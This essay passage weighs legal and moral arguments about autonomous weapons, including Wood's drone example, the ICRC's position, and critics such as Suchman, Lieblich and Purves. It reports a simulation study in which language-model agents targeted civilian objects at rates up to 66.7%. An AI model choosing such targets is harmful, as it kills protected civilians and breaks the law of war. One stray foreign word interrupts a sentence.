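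The number of lives this saves is uncertain, because the highest estimate of mistakes equals the lowest estimate of civilians inside. The drone saves nobody if there are five civilians and it makes five mistakes, but it saves seven if there are ten civilians and it makes three. If it shoots about half of the civilians it meets, which roughly fits both ranges, it saves between two and five. By this argument, even a drone with such dreadful recognition is preferable, because the alternative kills everyone.

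Wood says that his numbers are only illustrative. His comparison hardly depends on the limit of 20, which readers are most likely to dispute because there is no accepted way to derive such a figure. If the bomb is proportionate, so is a drone that kills fewer people for the same advantage. If the limit were seven, the drone would still be within it, though the bomb might not be.

The argument depends more on other premises, including that the commander knows the drone's error rate in advance for that building, in that light, with those people. Whether anyone can know this depends on how well recognition software performs outside its tests. If the drone in fact shot every civilian inside, the only argument for using it would be that it posed little risk to the office workers.

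The example also treats the two weapons as militarily equal, although the bomb destroys the building and the drone leaves its radios, computers and maps intact. If replacement officers could run the war from the same rooms by evening, the commander would have a reason to prefer the bomb, because military considerations help determine which precautions count as feasible.

The example also limits the commander to two options. A commander might be able to wait until the cleaners had gone home, or send soldiers. The drone may also have a better setting. In the example, it identifies every soldier by his combat dress, so the software that looks for carried weapons adds no soldiers to the total, only cleaners whose mops it mistakes for weapons. If the operator could switch that software off, the drone would kill the same soldiers and few or no civilians, and by Wood's own reasoning the commander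 would have to switch it off.

### Killed by mistake or killed incidentally

Wood considers an objection that doesn't depend on the numbers. The bomb kills the cleaner because she is near a military target, but the drone picks her out, aims at her and shoots. Article 51 prohibits making civilians the object of attack, and an attack that breaches this rule is unlawful even if it is proportionate.

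Wood replies that neither the commander nor the drone broke the rule. At launch, the commander directed the drone at a command centre, which is a lawful target. If the drone's poor discrimination made that unlawful, using a bomb would be worse, because a bomb can't discriminate at all. The commander does nothing further when the drone shoots the cleaner, and the drone can't break the rule because it is not an agent. Wood concludes that the deaths are incidental with both weapons, and that the law permits proportionate incidental deaths, even if the commander fully expects them.

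The comparison with the bomb is weaker than it first seems. The bomb hits the building the commander chose, while the drone shoots individuals who fit a target profile, and the commander knows that the software applies this profile to cleaners with mops. If he sent in a squad that he knew would shoot anyone holding a broom, it would be strange to call those deaths incidental because his order mentioned only the building. Wood could reply that soldiers are agents and would commit the breach themselves. But if there are no soldiers, the commander is the only person left who can answer for the choice of victims.

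Other scholars think the bomb breaches distinction too, because destroying the centre is certain to kill the civilians inside. Wood says the International Criminal Court would agree with them. He rejects this view because it would let an enemy protect any headquarters by forcing civilians into it.

### One attack or several

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Wood argues that an act needs an actor, and that the drone makes no choices and only "executes processes", much as a shell follows the path the gun gave it. On this reading, the commander makes one attack, on the command centre. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025), he uses related reasoning against a strong version of the demand for "meaningful human control".

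His critics can accept that machines don't act. The British campaign group Article 36 similarly told the UN weapons talks in *Possible challenges to IHL due to increasing degrees of autonomy* (2015; IHL is international humanitarian law) that machines do not make "legal judgements". But it drew the opposite conclusion, that people must apply the rules to each attack in its own circumstances.

Like Wood, the ICRC holds that a human carries out the attack, and it also focuses on the moment of activation. It differs from him in counting each strike as a separate attack, though each still begins at activation. The ICRC finds support in the landmine rules that states agreed in 1996, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

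Applied to the command centre, the two readings give opposite answers:

| | Wood's reading | The ICRC's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks by the drone | One, on the command centre | One for each person it engages |
| Position of the cleaners | Incidental victims | Targets of three to five of the attacks |
| Role of the limit of 20 deaths | It covers them | It doesn't apply to them |
| Result | The drone is lawful and may be obligatory | The drone is unlawful, because the commander expects some strikes to hit civilians |

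The best argument for Wood's position is that the ICRC's reading could lead to more civilian deaths in this case. The bomb makes a single strike on a lawful target, and Wood has assumed that the strike is proportionate. So under the ICRC's reading, the commander could kill ten civilians with the bomb but could not kill five with the drone. The ICRC can say that he should look for another method, such as a raid by soldiers, but that doesn't help if there is no other method.

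But Wood's reading causes problems in larger operations. If a single launch against a named place is one attack, a commander might name a whole district, release the drone for a week, and count everyone it wrongly shoots as incidental harm. Wood recognises that a weapon without limits on time and area could be very dangerous, and he would rely on the rules on proportionality and precautions to prevent such a use. His definition of an attack doesn't help, because it sets no limit on the size of the place.

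In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack*, Jonathan Kwik rejects both very narrow and very broad readings of "attack" and groups strikes by how close together they are in time and space. The Asser Institute's *Balancing military and humanitarian interests* (2024) gives his example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon at noon. The weapon fires seven shots at four tanks, and at three o'clock the commander uses it against tanks again. The noon deployment alone could count as one attack, four attacks or seven.

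By that test, several shots inside one building within a few minutes would probably form one attack, while a week of shots across a district would not. This would help Wood count attacks, but it wouldn't show that the cleaner's death is incidental, because a single attack can be aimed at several people.

### Surrender, wounds and what the commander knew

Wood rejects the critics' claim that machines cannot recognise surrender because they cannot read intentions. He argues that the law doesn't require anyone to read minds, since Article 41 leaves it to the fighter to make his intention clear. A surrendering fighter must stop fighting, and he can signal his intention by raising his hands, laying down his weapon, showing a white flag or calling out. Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise this behaviour, and he cites reports that some South Korean sentry guns can already demand surrender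 and recognise several signs of it.

The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as one, while the United States and Canada treat it as a wish to negotiate. A soldier putting down his rifle may produce much the same sensor data as one about to raise it.

Wood is right about the legal standard, but software that detects only posture may not recognize a gesture that would be clear to someone who had watched the last minute of fighting. Sentry guns also have an easier task than most weapons, because after a gun orders an intruder to surrender, its software can check for a specific response. A drone entering a dark corridor lacks this advantage unless it also calls out and waits for a response.

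Whether a wounded fighter may be attacked depends on whether he can still defend himself. A badly wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. What an attacker should recognise also depends on the attacker's position. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the people in front of them. A pilot on a second strafing run has almost no way to know whom the first run wounded, and Wood says the law doesn't require the impossible.

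He bases this on the Rendulic Rule, under which a court judges commanders by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The rule is named after Lothar Rendulic, a German general. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him in 1948 of needlessly devastating northern Norway, because he had honestly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. Anderson and colleagues cite a German declaration on Article 57 that similarly excludes judgement by hindsight.

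The rule protects a commander whose weapon does something that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but not one who failed to ask. The ICRC stresses that commanders must do everything feasible to obtain up-to-date information, and an army's own test results are surely available to its commanders. The rule doesn't protect the commander in the command-centre example, because that commander expects the mistakes.

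A standard that depends on what the attacker can see need not reward armies for buying drones with bad cameras. Wood says that technical limits are no excuse and that they restrict where a commander may use the weapon. The duty to choose the less harmful weapon would also count against using the drone with the bad camera if the army had a better one.

Wood's remarks on wounded fighters raise a problem for his own drone. Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood writes that autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least some ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless the mission means the problem cannot arise, as a single strike might. The drone in the command centre can recognise uniforms and weapons, and he expects it to kill every soldier inside. The bomb gives nobody time to surrender, but the drone presumably shoots people one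 after another, so an officer who hears the first shots could put up his hands and would then be protected. As Wood describes it, the drone would shoot him anyway because he is in uniform. To meet Wood's own standard, it would need to recognise surrender, which he thinks machines can do.

### Machines compared with soldiers

If commanders must choose the least harmful means, they need to know how autonomous weapons compare with soldiers as well as with bombs. Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban*, complain that the debate has focused on the limits of machines and neglected those of people. They propose breaking each legal duty into mental tasks and comparing how well soldiers and machines perform each task now and how much they might improve at it.

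They apply this to two cases. In the first, an attacker sees a civilian truck loaded with building supplies. To spare it, he must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is civilian, and that it isn't carrying ammunition. In the second, from the war in Afghanistan, women and girls were cutting grass with metal sickles, which American soldiers took for guns. Earlier attacks in the area had led the soldiers to expect hostility, and they assumed the farmers were men because they saw no headscarves. The women were using the headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one woman and injured four other people, aged six to seventeen.

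Trabucco and Heller connect such errors with research on stress, lack of sleep, divided attention and the tendency to see enemies where one expects them. One experiment found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A machine doesn't get tired or frightened, and carrying a weapon wouldn't affect how it classifies a sickle.

Their most striking figure is weaker evidence. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces' own fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost, or 77%. That proves crews made terrible mistakes. But the percentage is high partly because other causes destroyed only eight vehicles, and it doesn't measure how often crews misidentified what they saw. It also concerns friendly vehicles, not civilians.

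A machine without human biases could make the same mistake. Wood imagines a drone that mistakes mops for rifles because they are long and thin, as some farm tools are. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, he proposes that a weapon fire only on people who take a direct part in the fighting, for example by aiming a gun at friendly troops. A cautious program would treat lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone as civilians, although some of them are lawful targets. This rule would have protected the women in Afghanistan if the software didn't mistake a sickle for an aimed gun.

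Trabucco and Heller call their analysis "impressionistic" and say that further research is needed to settle whether machines or soldiers would do better in these two cases. They think the analysis gives reason to believe that machines will eventually follow the law better than soldiers in at least some combat situations. They add that the duty of precautions obliges a state with autonomous weapons to choose the weapon or the soldier, whichever is more likely to comply.

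Some critics object to comparing how well people and machines comply with the law. Bo calls the comparison conceptually "problematic", and Schwarz and Renic call it unproductive. Heller answers them in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Their objection is hard to accept when a commander has both soldiers and machines and must pick whichever endangers civilians less, unless the law reserves the judgement for people however well machines perform. Schwarz and Renic are more convincing when they insist on comparing soldiers with autonomous violence as it actually occurs, not with an imagined system. *Beyond the Ban* compares the recorded mistakes of real soldiers largely with what machines may one day be able to do.

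## The case that legal judgement cannot be written as rules

According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, the critics' core objection is that computers lack the "human-level judgment" needed to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Some critics do doubt that software can work out who is in front of it. Others are willing to suppose that it can, but object that nobody decides at the moment of killing, or that a machine has no reasons for what it does. Evidence that software can identify people correctly may not answer these other objections.

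Suppose an army puts an autonomous gun at a checkpoint outside a farming town. At dusk, a man in ordinary clothes walks towards it with a rifle on his shoulder. He may be a farmer who carries the rifle to ward off cattle thieves, a guard on his way to a night shift, or a fighter from the armed group the army is fighting. The farmer and the guard are civilians, though the guard's work might count as taking a direct part in the fighting. The fighter is a lawful target. If there is doubt whether the man is a civilian, Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat him as one.

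### What a rule leaves out

The first argument comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016), which she put to the UN weapons talks, she argues that soldiers always have to interpret a military rule in a particular situation, and that the rule cannot fully tell them how.

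The order "do not shoot civilians" works at the checkpoint because the soldiers use knowledge that isn't written in it. They may know that the man passes at six every evening, and they can hear him call a greeting and see that he carries the rifle as if he doesn't expect to use it. Suchman thinks nobody could have written all this into the order, since the people who write orders can't know the conditions in advance. She doesn't regard the vagueness as a defect, because competent people fill in the details, which makes a general rule useful in many places.

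On Suchman's account, programmers have to specify without ambiguity the conditions under which the machine should act, but the law gives them no definition of a civilian that they could turn into code. Protocol I essentially defines civilians as people who are not combatants. Cameras and heat sensors may establish that a figure on the road is a human being with a rifle, but a farmer, a guard or a fighter could fit that description. Citing the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Suchman adds that the common-sense reasoning needed to tell them apart appears to be "computationally intractable", meaning that a computer could not do it in any practical amount of time.

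The words of the law cause a separate difficulty. *Closing the Loop* (2026) recounts the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that general terms have a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt" around it. A rule against vehicles in the park clearly covers a car, but less clearly a bicycle, a toy car or a tank used as a war memorial. Hart argued that judges have to use discretion in the penumbra.

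Hart's problem would remain even if engineers solved Suchman's. Suppose the gun's data included every fact about the man. He is a guard employed by a private company, and he is going to protect a fuel store that supplies both the armed group and the town's bakeries. Two honest lawyers could still disagree about whether he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and better sensors wouldn't help them because they already agree on the facts.

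The best reply to Suchman is that modern software doesn't need a definition. Image-recognition programs learn from labelled pictures to pick out dogs, although nobody has defined a dog for them. Software might learn to tell farmers from fighters in the same way, using thousands of recorded encounters. Suchman anticipated this reply in a footnote, where she wrote that learning systems still depend on data in formats that people have specified, while the situations people face are open-ended.

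That was a fair description of most systems in 2016. It is less true of current models, which take in speech, pictures and text together and can use a detail that no designer listed. But the detail still has to reach the machine. If a sergeant knows a man is a farmer because she bought eggs from him, training can't give that knowledge to a weapon that has no record of the purchase. Training also requires examples in which someone has established who each person was, and armies don't always find this out, even about people they have shot.

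Another reply is that soldiers also follow trained rules. Armies drill checkpoint crews in a sequence, such as a shouted order, then a warning shot, then aimed fire. The philosopher MacIntosh (2017) argues that, ethically, deploying a robot is "not much different" from deploying a soldier, since in both cases people hand the task to an agent they don't then directly control. He is right about control, because an officer who posts a sentry for the night has also delegated the decision. But the comparison supports using the robot only if it can do the job about as well as the sentry, which Suchman disputes. The drill tends to support her, because it works much better if a soldier notices when the person approaching is deaf and can't hear the order.

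Suchman also doubts that testing could settle the matter. She borrows a distinction from the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software planned for the American missile shield of the 1980s. A simulation, like a formal proof, can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the conditions the program will face. Only repeated trials in realistic conditions could establish that, and she thinks such trials are impossible for complex lethal weapons.

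That was plainly right for the missile shield, since the first realistic trial would have been a nuclear war. A checkpoint is different because an army could run the software beside its soldiers for a year with the gun disconnected, and compare what the software would have done with what the soldiers learned about each man. The trial would make the machine look better than it is, because fighters would start trying to fool it only once the gun was live. The results would still be evidence, and Suchman is right that people who want to field the weapon should have to produce it. Her argument doesn't count against a gun that shoots down missiles, because she sets aside defensive weapons that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices.

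### Three difficulties of following the law

In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), Kevin Schieman of the US Military Academy at West Point is more cautious than Suchman and doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. He thinks people underestimate how hard it is to follow a law because they are so good at it themselves, and he identifies three sources of the difficulty.

One difficulty is that rules vary widely. "Do not fire beyond the white post" needs almost no interpretation, while "treat people with respect" applies to countless situations without describing any of them. Some rules forbid actions, and others require or permit them. The law contains rules of all these kinds, and a soldier has to apply them together.

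Legal judgement is also hard to write as rules because the meanings of words shift. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, and Schieman observes that the whole rule depends on the word "reasonable". The rule is very strict if the standard is high and restricts hardly anybody if it is low. Ordinary speakers judge what is reasonable partly by social norms, which vary between communities. People also leave a lot unsaid. When Schieman tells his son not to hit people, he means something like "unless they are physically harming you", and he admits he struggles to state the exceptions precisely.

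The last difficulty, which he calls global reasoning, is that people have to interpret each rule in light of other rules and past cases. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally read this as a ban on assassination, which a newcomer would be unlikely to guess from the wording.

Suppose the man at the checkpoint is pushing a cart with a wounded neighbour in it. The cart has no red cross, the marking that identifies protected medical transport. Schieman reports that rules of engagement in counterinsurgencies have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles even when they seemed to be giving medical care, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Yet the Geneva rule exists to help the wounded, and the neighbour needs help with or without the marking. The text of the two rules is not enough to reconcile them.

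Schieman was writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, and he quoted a colleague's joke that machines "aren't even stupid". The joke has dated badly, and large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have eased some of the difficulties he raised much more than others.

Language models have helped most with the variety of rules. Designers no longer have to turn every rule into a logical formula, as they did for Arkin's ethical governor, because a model can read orders, treaties and exceptions in ordinary language. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal based on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief who had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. The legal question was whether such support is criminal only if it was "specifically directed" towards the crimes. The研究 precedent supplied with the appeal required specific direction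 in only some versions. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat or a Serb who mocked the tribunal, a difference with no legal relevance.

GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. In the original experiment, by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn, 31 American federal judges gave precedent less weight and tended to favour the sympathetic defendant. So even a model that is now old could handle a difficult point of war-crimes law. But the experimenters gave it an agreed statement of facts, which the gun at the checkpoint doesn't have, so the result doesn't answer Suchman's argument.

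Shifts in meaning are still a problem. Judges have begun to use language models to interpret contested words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that the models' answers to such questions are not very stable. Some models gave much the same answer whatever the scenario, rewording a question changed the answers, and the models agreed moderately at best with human judgements.

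*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared five models on 56 rules. Most models favoured broad readings, though the tendency varied with the model and the rule. At the checkpoint, a broad reading of "civilian" would spare the guard, while a broad reading of "direct part in hostilities" would get him killed. Human lawyers disagree about such terms too. An army can reduce the problem by writing its chosen reading into the orders, at least for the cases it foresees.

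Large models do fairly well at reasoning over everything relevant, but small ones do badly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military objectives close to protected buildings. The best model's recommendations complied with the law 92.0% of the time, and a small model's only 31.0%. Recommendations broke the law less often when models reasoned explicitly before answering. They got much worse when the researchers compressed the models to fit smaller hardware or withheld information.

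Whether 92% is a good score depends on how trained officers would do on the same scenarios, which are deliberately hard. The gap between the large and small models matters more, because a gun with a small model on board would have poor legal judgement, and consulting a large model in a distant data centre would require the radio link that autonomous weapons are meant to do without.

Knowing the law is also different from acting on it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as agents and chose targets. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. GPT-4o had followed precedent faithfully in the appeal, where its only task was to decide the legal question. Newer models may well do better in such simulations, but a good result on a legal exam wouldn't show that they do.

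Schieman considers the reply that commanders should perhaps want only a weapon whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not it understands the law. He has some sympathy with this idea, but he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something close to the rule, such as "don't target civilians, other things being equal", when the real rule has no such qualification. Nobody can tell from the network which rule it has learned, so the difference might appear only in an unusual case. He adds that such systems do well on cases that fall between their training examples and badly on cases outside that range.

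That is a good reason to be careful about where the gun is used. But an officer can't inspect the rule a nineteen-year-old soldier follows either, and she can't test him in ten thousand simulations of dusk, as she can the gun, to find out what he would do.

### Deciding in advance

In *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016) are concerned more with when somebody decides than with what the machine knows. They find the usual debate unsatisfying, and Lieblich (2016) explains why in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a presentation to the UN weapons talks. Critics who predict bad results can always be told that better technology is coming. Those who appeal to dignity and due process don't explain why these matter in war, where nobody traditionally expected either.

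Their own argument comes from administrative law, which governs how officials use their power. Most modern wars, they argue, are fought between a state and an armed group, often in a place where no government can protect the inhabitants. The attacking army then has power over individuals much as an official does. Officials must consider each case and may not commit themselves to a decision beforehand, both out of respect for the person affected and because people foresee too little to make good decisions far in advance. Lieblich finds a similar idea in Article 57, which requires "constant care" in military operations.

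On this view, an autonomous weapon carries out a decision that people made in advance, and it cannot reconsider whether that decision suits the case. Lieblich concludes that using such a weapon to kill is arbitrary, even if the immediate results are acceptable.

This argument is strong at a checkpoint, where the army is in effect governing the road. Lieblich asks whether states would accept autonomous weapons where their own citizens might be hit, and he cites a 1995 European Union directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. A battle between warships is less like government. Lieblich extends the argument to enemy soldiers more tentatively, arguing that someone must at least judge whether a soldier is hors de combat.

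One objection is that programmers have already exercised discretion. He replies that they exercised it too early, which is his complaint. Another is that the commander exercises it at launch. He replies that either she can't predict what the weapon will do, or she can predict it exactly, in which case the weapon is too simple to meet the law's standards. The second half of this reply is too hasty, because a gun that fires only at incoming missiles is predictable, and over an empty sea it doesn't need to be sophisticated to meet those standards.

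Arkin has proposed that an autonomous weapon should hold its fire when in doubt. Lieblich replies that recognising a situation as complex itself requires discretion.

He is half right. Software can estimate its own uncertainty and hold fire when that uncertainty is too high, without identifying what makes the case unusual. If the estimates are good, this will spare many farmers. It fails when the software misidentifies someone but estimates low uncertainty, for instance because the farmer has wrapped a scarf round his face against the dust, as the local fighters do. Holding fire can also lead to deaths if the man is bringing a bomb to the barracks behind the gun.

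Another problem for the argument is that nobody can recall a bullet after firing it. Lieblich answers that circumstances rarely change between the shot and the impact, while an autonomous weapon may operate for a long time. He accepts the comparison with landmines and treats it as an objection to landmines too. But if the problem is the time that passes, the argument is stronger against long deployments than against autonomy itself, because an officer who switches an autonomous gun on during an assault and off five minutes later has given up little discretion.

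*British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, an English case Lieblich cites, is also less strict than his argument. The House of Lords upheld a ministry's policy of refusing grants for items that cost less than £25. The judges held that officials may follow a policy if they are willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. A gun that referred unusual cases to an officer might meet that standard. Lieblich could answer that this concedes his point, since a weapon that people can adjust until the last minute may not be autonomous.

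Soldiers, too, carry out decisions that other people made earlier. Orders are partly meant to save soldiers from weighing everything again, and military law generally expects them to refuse only orders that are manifestly unlawful. If lawyers have already cleared an order, the soldier may exercise little of the discretion that the argument requires. He can still notice that something has gone badly wrong, which is very valuable but takes less judgement than considering each case on its merits.

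Lieblich's conclusion holds only as long as machines can't exercise true discretion, which he ties to metacognition, the ability to reflect on one's own thinking. Current models can check and revise their own reasoning, but people disagree about whether that counts as metacognition. The philosopher Peter Asaro relies on a premise that would hold even if machines could exercise true discretion. He argues that human judgement is part of what justice is, so nobody can delegate justice to an automated process. Lieblich quotes him as saying that due process includes "the right to question the rules" and to appeal to human understanding.

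It is hard to see how the man at the checkpoint enjoys that right when a frightened private shoots him from eighty metres away. Asaro's premise suits arrests and trials, but to apply it to combat, he would need to show that human combatants have ever honoured that right.

### The choice not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey*, an essay in Columbia's human rights law review, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume that autonomous weapons can follow the law at least as well as soldiers, but still object to them. They start from the premise that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never oblige them to.

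They use a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer took from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot but didn't, partly because the trousers made the man "visibly a fellow-creature".

Suppose the man at the checkpoint is known to be a fighter and is walking home with a sack of flour. A soldier might let him pass, out of pity or for no reason she could give, but a gun set to shoot fighters will shoot him. Shany and Shereshevsky think the loss of that choice matters in itself, because they regard the sense that life is not scripted in advance as part of human dignity, for the soldier as well as the target. They also fear that machines might always use the full extent of permitted force, whereas armies that rely on people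 don't attack every lawful target.

Human Rights Watch had made a related argument in its report *Losing Humanity*. As quoted in Michael Schmitt's reply, the report held that autonomous weapons would fail to meet legal standards and would also undermine safeguards for civilians, including human compassion. Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, answers the legal objection by pointing out that weapons unable to meet the standards are already unlawful, without a new ban. Human Rights Watch's *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2014) nonetheless calls new law the best solution, which makes sense if states can't agree on which weapons fail the standards. Schmitt's answer also doesn't address the point about compassion, since the law doesn't require compassion.

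But a commander can order restraint in advance. She might set the gun to ignore anyone who isn't aiming a weapon, and it would do so just as reliably the day after her friend was killed. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that machines more restrained than the law requires would weaken part of their argument, though they note that this mercy would also be programmed in advance. They see few signs that states plan to build such machines. They also accept that if autonomous weapons reduced suffering enough, this could override their objection.

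Mercy that depends on feeling is also uneven. The federal judges in the war-crimes experiment treated the remorseful Croat more kindly than the mocking Serb, although the law was the same for both. At a checkpoint, a soldier might wave through men who remind him of his uncle and stop looking for reasons to spare the rest. Kevin Jon Heller insists that anyone who counts the times soldiers showed compassion must also count the times they failed to and killed civilians on purpose.

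### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons on moral rather than legal grounds. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a summary of the paper, both objections rest on the premise that decisions in war should be made by someone who is capable of moral judgement and can be held to account.

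They first object that nobody can codify morality. No list of principles gives the right answer in every case without judgement, so a machine that works from a list will make moral mistakes. This goes further than Suchman or Hart. Even if the gun identified the man as a fighter with certainty, and the law clearly allowed the shot, killing him might still be wrong. Philosophers who otherwise disagree accept some version of the premise. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought that human affairs were too complicated for rules of conduct without exceptions.

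Here, too, the best reply is that learned systems don't need a list of rules. A model trained on vast numbers of human judgements about particular cases might judge new ones well without anyone codifying morality, roughly as people do. It might also pick up the bad judgements, but that is a question about its performance, which people can test.

Their second objection is that even a machine that chose as well as a person could not act for the right reasons, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. They ask the reader to imagine a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill members of the group he hates, but who shoots only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, even if a decent soldier would have shot the same people. The machine is more like a sociopath, who isn't moved by moral considerations, and people would be uneasy about sending him too.

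One objection is that the gun doesn't need reasons of its own, because the officer who put it there has hers. She wanted to keep bombers out of the town, and nobody asks whether a bullet acted for the right reasons. Purves and his co-authors would answer that the gun, unlike a bullet, chooses whom to kill. They accept the awkward consequence that a landmine that could tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary landmine escapes. They add that the better mine's advantages have to be weighed against that objection.

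They treat the objection in general as a reason that always applies but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, considers the argument unsound. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three people who devised the argument, later returned to the subject with Skerker. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, the three acknowledge that critics have had trouble explaining why it should matter morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. They also ask whether the usual worries apply equally to weapons that people guide from a distance.

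### If the machine killed fewer farmers

Amanda Sharkey, who writes on the ethics of robots, divides objections to autonomous weapons into those about whether the weapons can follow the law and those that would remain even if they could. The checkpoint example offers a way to sort them. Suppose a fair test on many roads found that the gun killed one farmer for every ten that soldiers killed.

Suchman's argument would then fail for those roads, no matter how the software got its results. So would most of Schieman's, except his worry about cases unlike any in the trial. Doubts about whether particular words covered the guard would remain, but lawyers could settle many of them before anyone switched the gun on. If the trial also counted killings that were lawful but wrong, the objection that nobody can codify morality would be much weaker. These are all arguments about harm, so evidence about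 how the machines perform can answer them.

Lieblich and Benvenisti make two claims. The first, that decisions made in advance turn out worse in the long run, is about harm, and the trial would be evidence against it. The second, that a state owes each person individual consideration, is not about harm, and neither are Asaro's view of justice and the demand for the right reasons. On these views, using the gun wrongs the man even when it identifies him correctly.

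Several who object on such grounds, including Purves and colleagues and Shany and Shereshevsky, allow that an extreme case could be decided by the number of lives saved. Saving nine farmers out of ten looks like such a case. Lieblich's conclusion contains no similar exception. One can also believe that the weapons would do good and that something is wrong with them. *Robots and Respect* argues that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but still defends the intuition that such targeting is ethically problematic.

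The argument about the choice not to shoot concerns deaths as well as dignity. An autonomous weapon that never shot a civilian, but shot every fighter it lawfully could, might kill more people than soldiers who sometimes let fighters go. The additional dead would be fighters, so a count of civilian casualties would not include them.

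## The case for limiting where, when and against what the weapons are used

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to judge whether the attack is lawful before knowing what the weapon will hit. Wood thinks a commander who knows the weapon's faults can make that judgement, even in a city. The ICRC thinks a commander can make it only after people have made the range of possible strikes very small. It considers the limits people place on the weapon's use to be the most important constraints.

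In its December 2025 position paper, the ICRC argues that users who can't know what will trigger a strike must judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change in the surroundings. Nobody can do that for a weapon that roams a province for a day, but it becomes feasible for a weapon that can strike only one kind of object, a few times, in a small area and over a short period.

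### What each limit contributes

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the limits work. Suppose some loitering munitions strike vehicles with the outline of an army lorry. In a certain district, a civilian lorry with the same outline drives into each square kilometre about once every ten hours. The expected number of civilian lorries that could trigger a strike is then:

**0.1 × area in square kilometres × hours**

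The munitions would meet 50 lorries on average if they searched 100 square kilometres for five hours, but would have roughly one chance in ten of meeting a single lorry if they searched two square kilometres for half an hour.

The choice of target can matter even more. Suppose the commander loads a target profile for tanks instead, and the software mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a tank. The wide search then produces 0.05 expected errors, half as many as the narrow search for lorries. A cap on the number of strikes stops a bad target profile from causing the same mistake fifty times, though it doesn't prevent the first one.

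The weakest assumption is that traffic stays steady. If people flee a nearby town, fifty lorries may cross the same two square kilometres within the half-hour. A short deployment leaves less time for such changes. The ICRC also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, it wants the weapon to destroy or disable itself.

The ICRC attaches no figures to these limits. At the expert group's final session, its delegate pointed out that the measures under discussion set no maximum area or time, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Without figures, the ICRC's test is hard to apply in borderline cases. Under its position paper, users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful. A one-in-ten chance of an unlawful strike clearly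 fails that test, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance might too. Elsewhere in the paper, users need only predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which requires someone to judge what is reasonable.

### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapon outright and restricts the rest.

It would ban weapons whose functioning and effects the user cannot understand, predict and explain, because using one is like firing blind. One example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after it is activated. Another is a complex swarm, whose behaviour designers may be able to describe only as probabilities.

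Gunners rely on probabilities too, since shells scatter around the aim point, but they have measured the scatter. The ban on unpredictable weapons makes good sense for a weapon that keeps learning in flight, because its software changes after the army tests it. The ban is harder to justify for software that is trained on pictures in a laboratory and then stays fixed. The ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable, without making this distinction. Applied strictly, the ban could rule out image recognition that helps a weapon tell a bus from a troop carrier.

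The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. Whether someone is a lawful target can depend on their intentions and can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for himself, but soldiers may attack him while he is taking them to the enemy. A sensor would detect no difference between the two cases. The ICRC also fears that swarms unable to recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers would leave no survivors.

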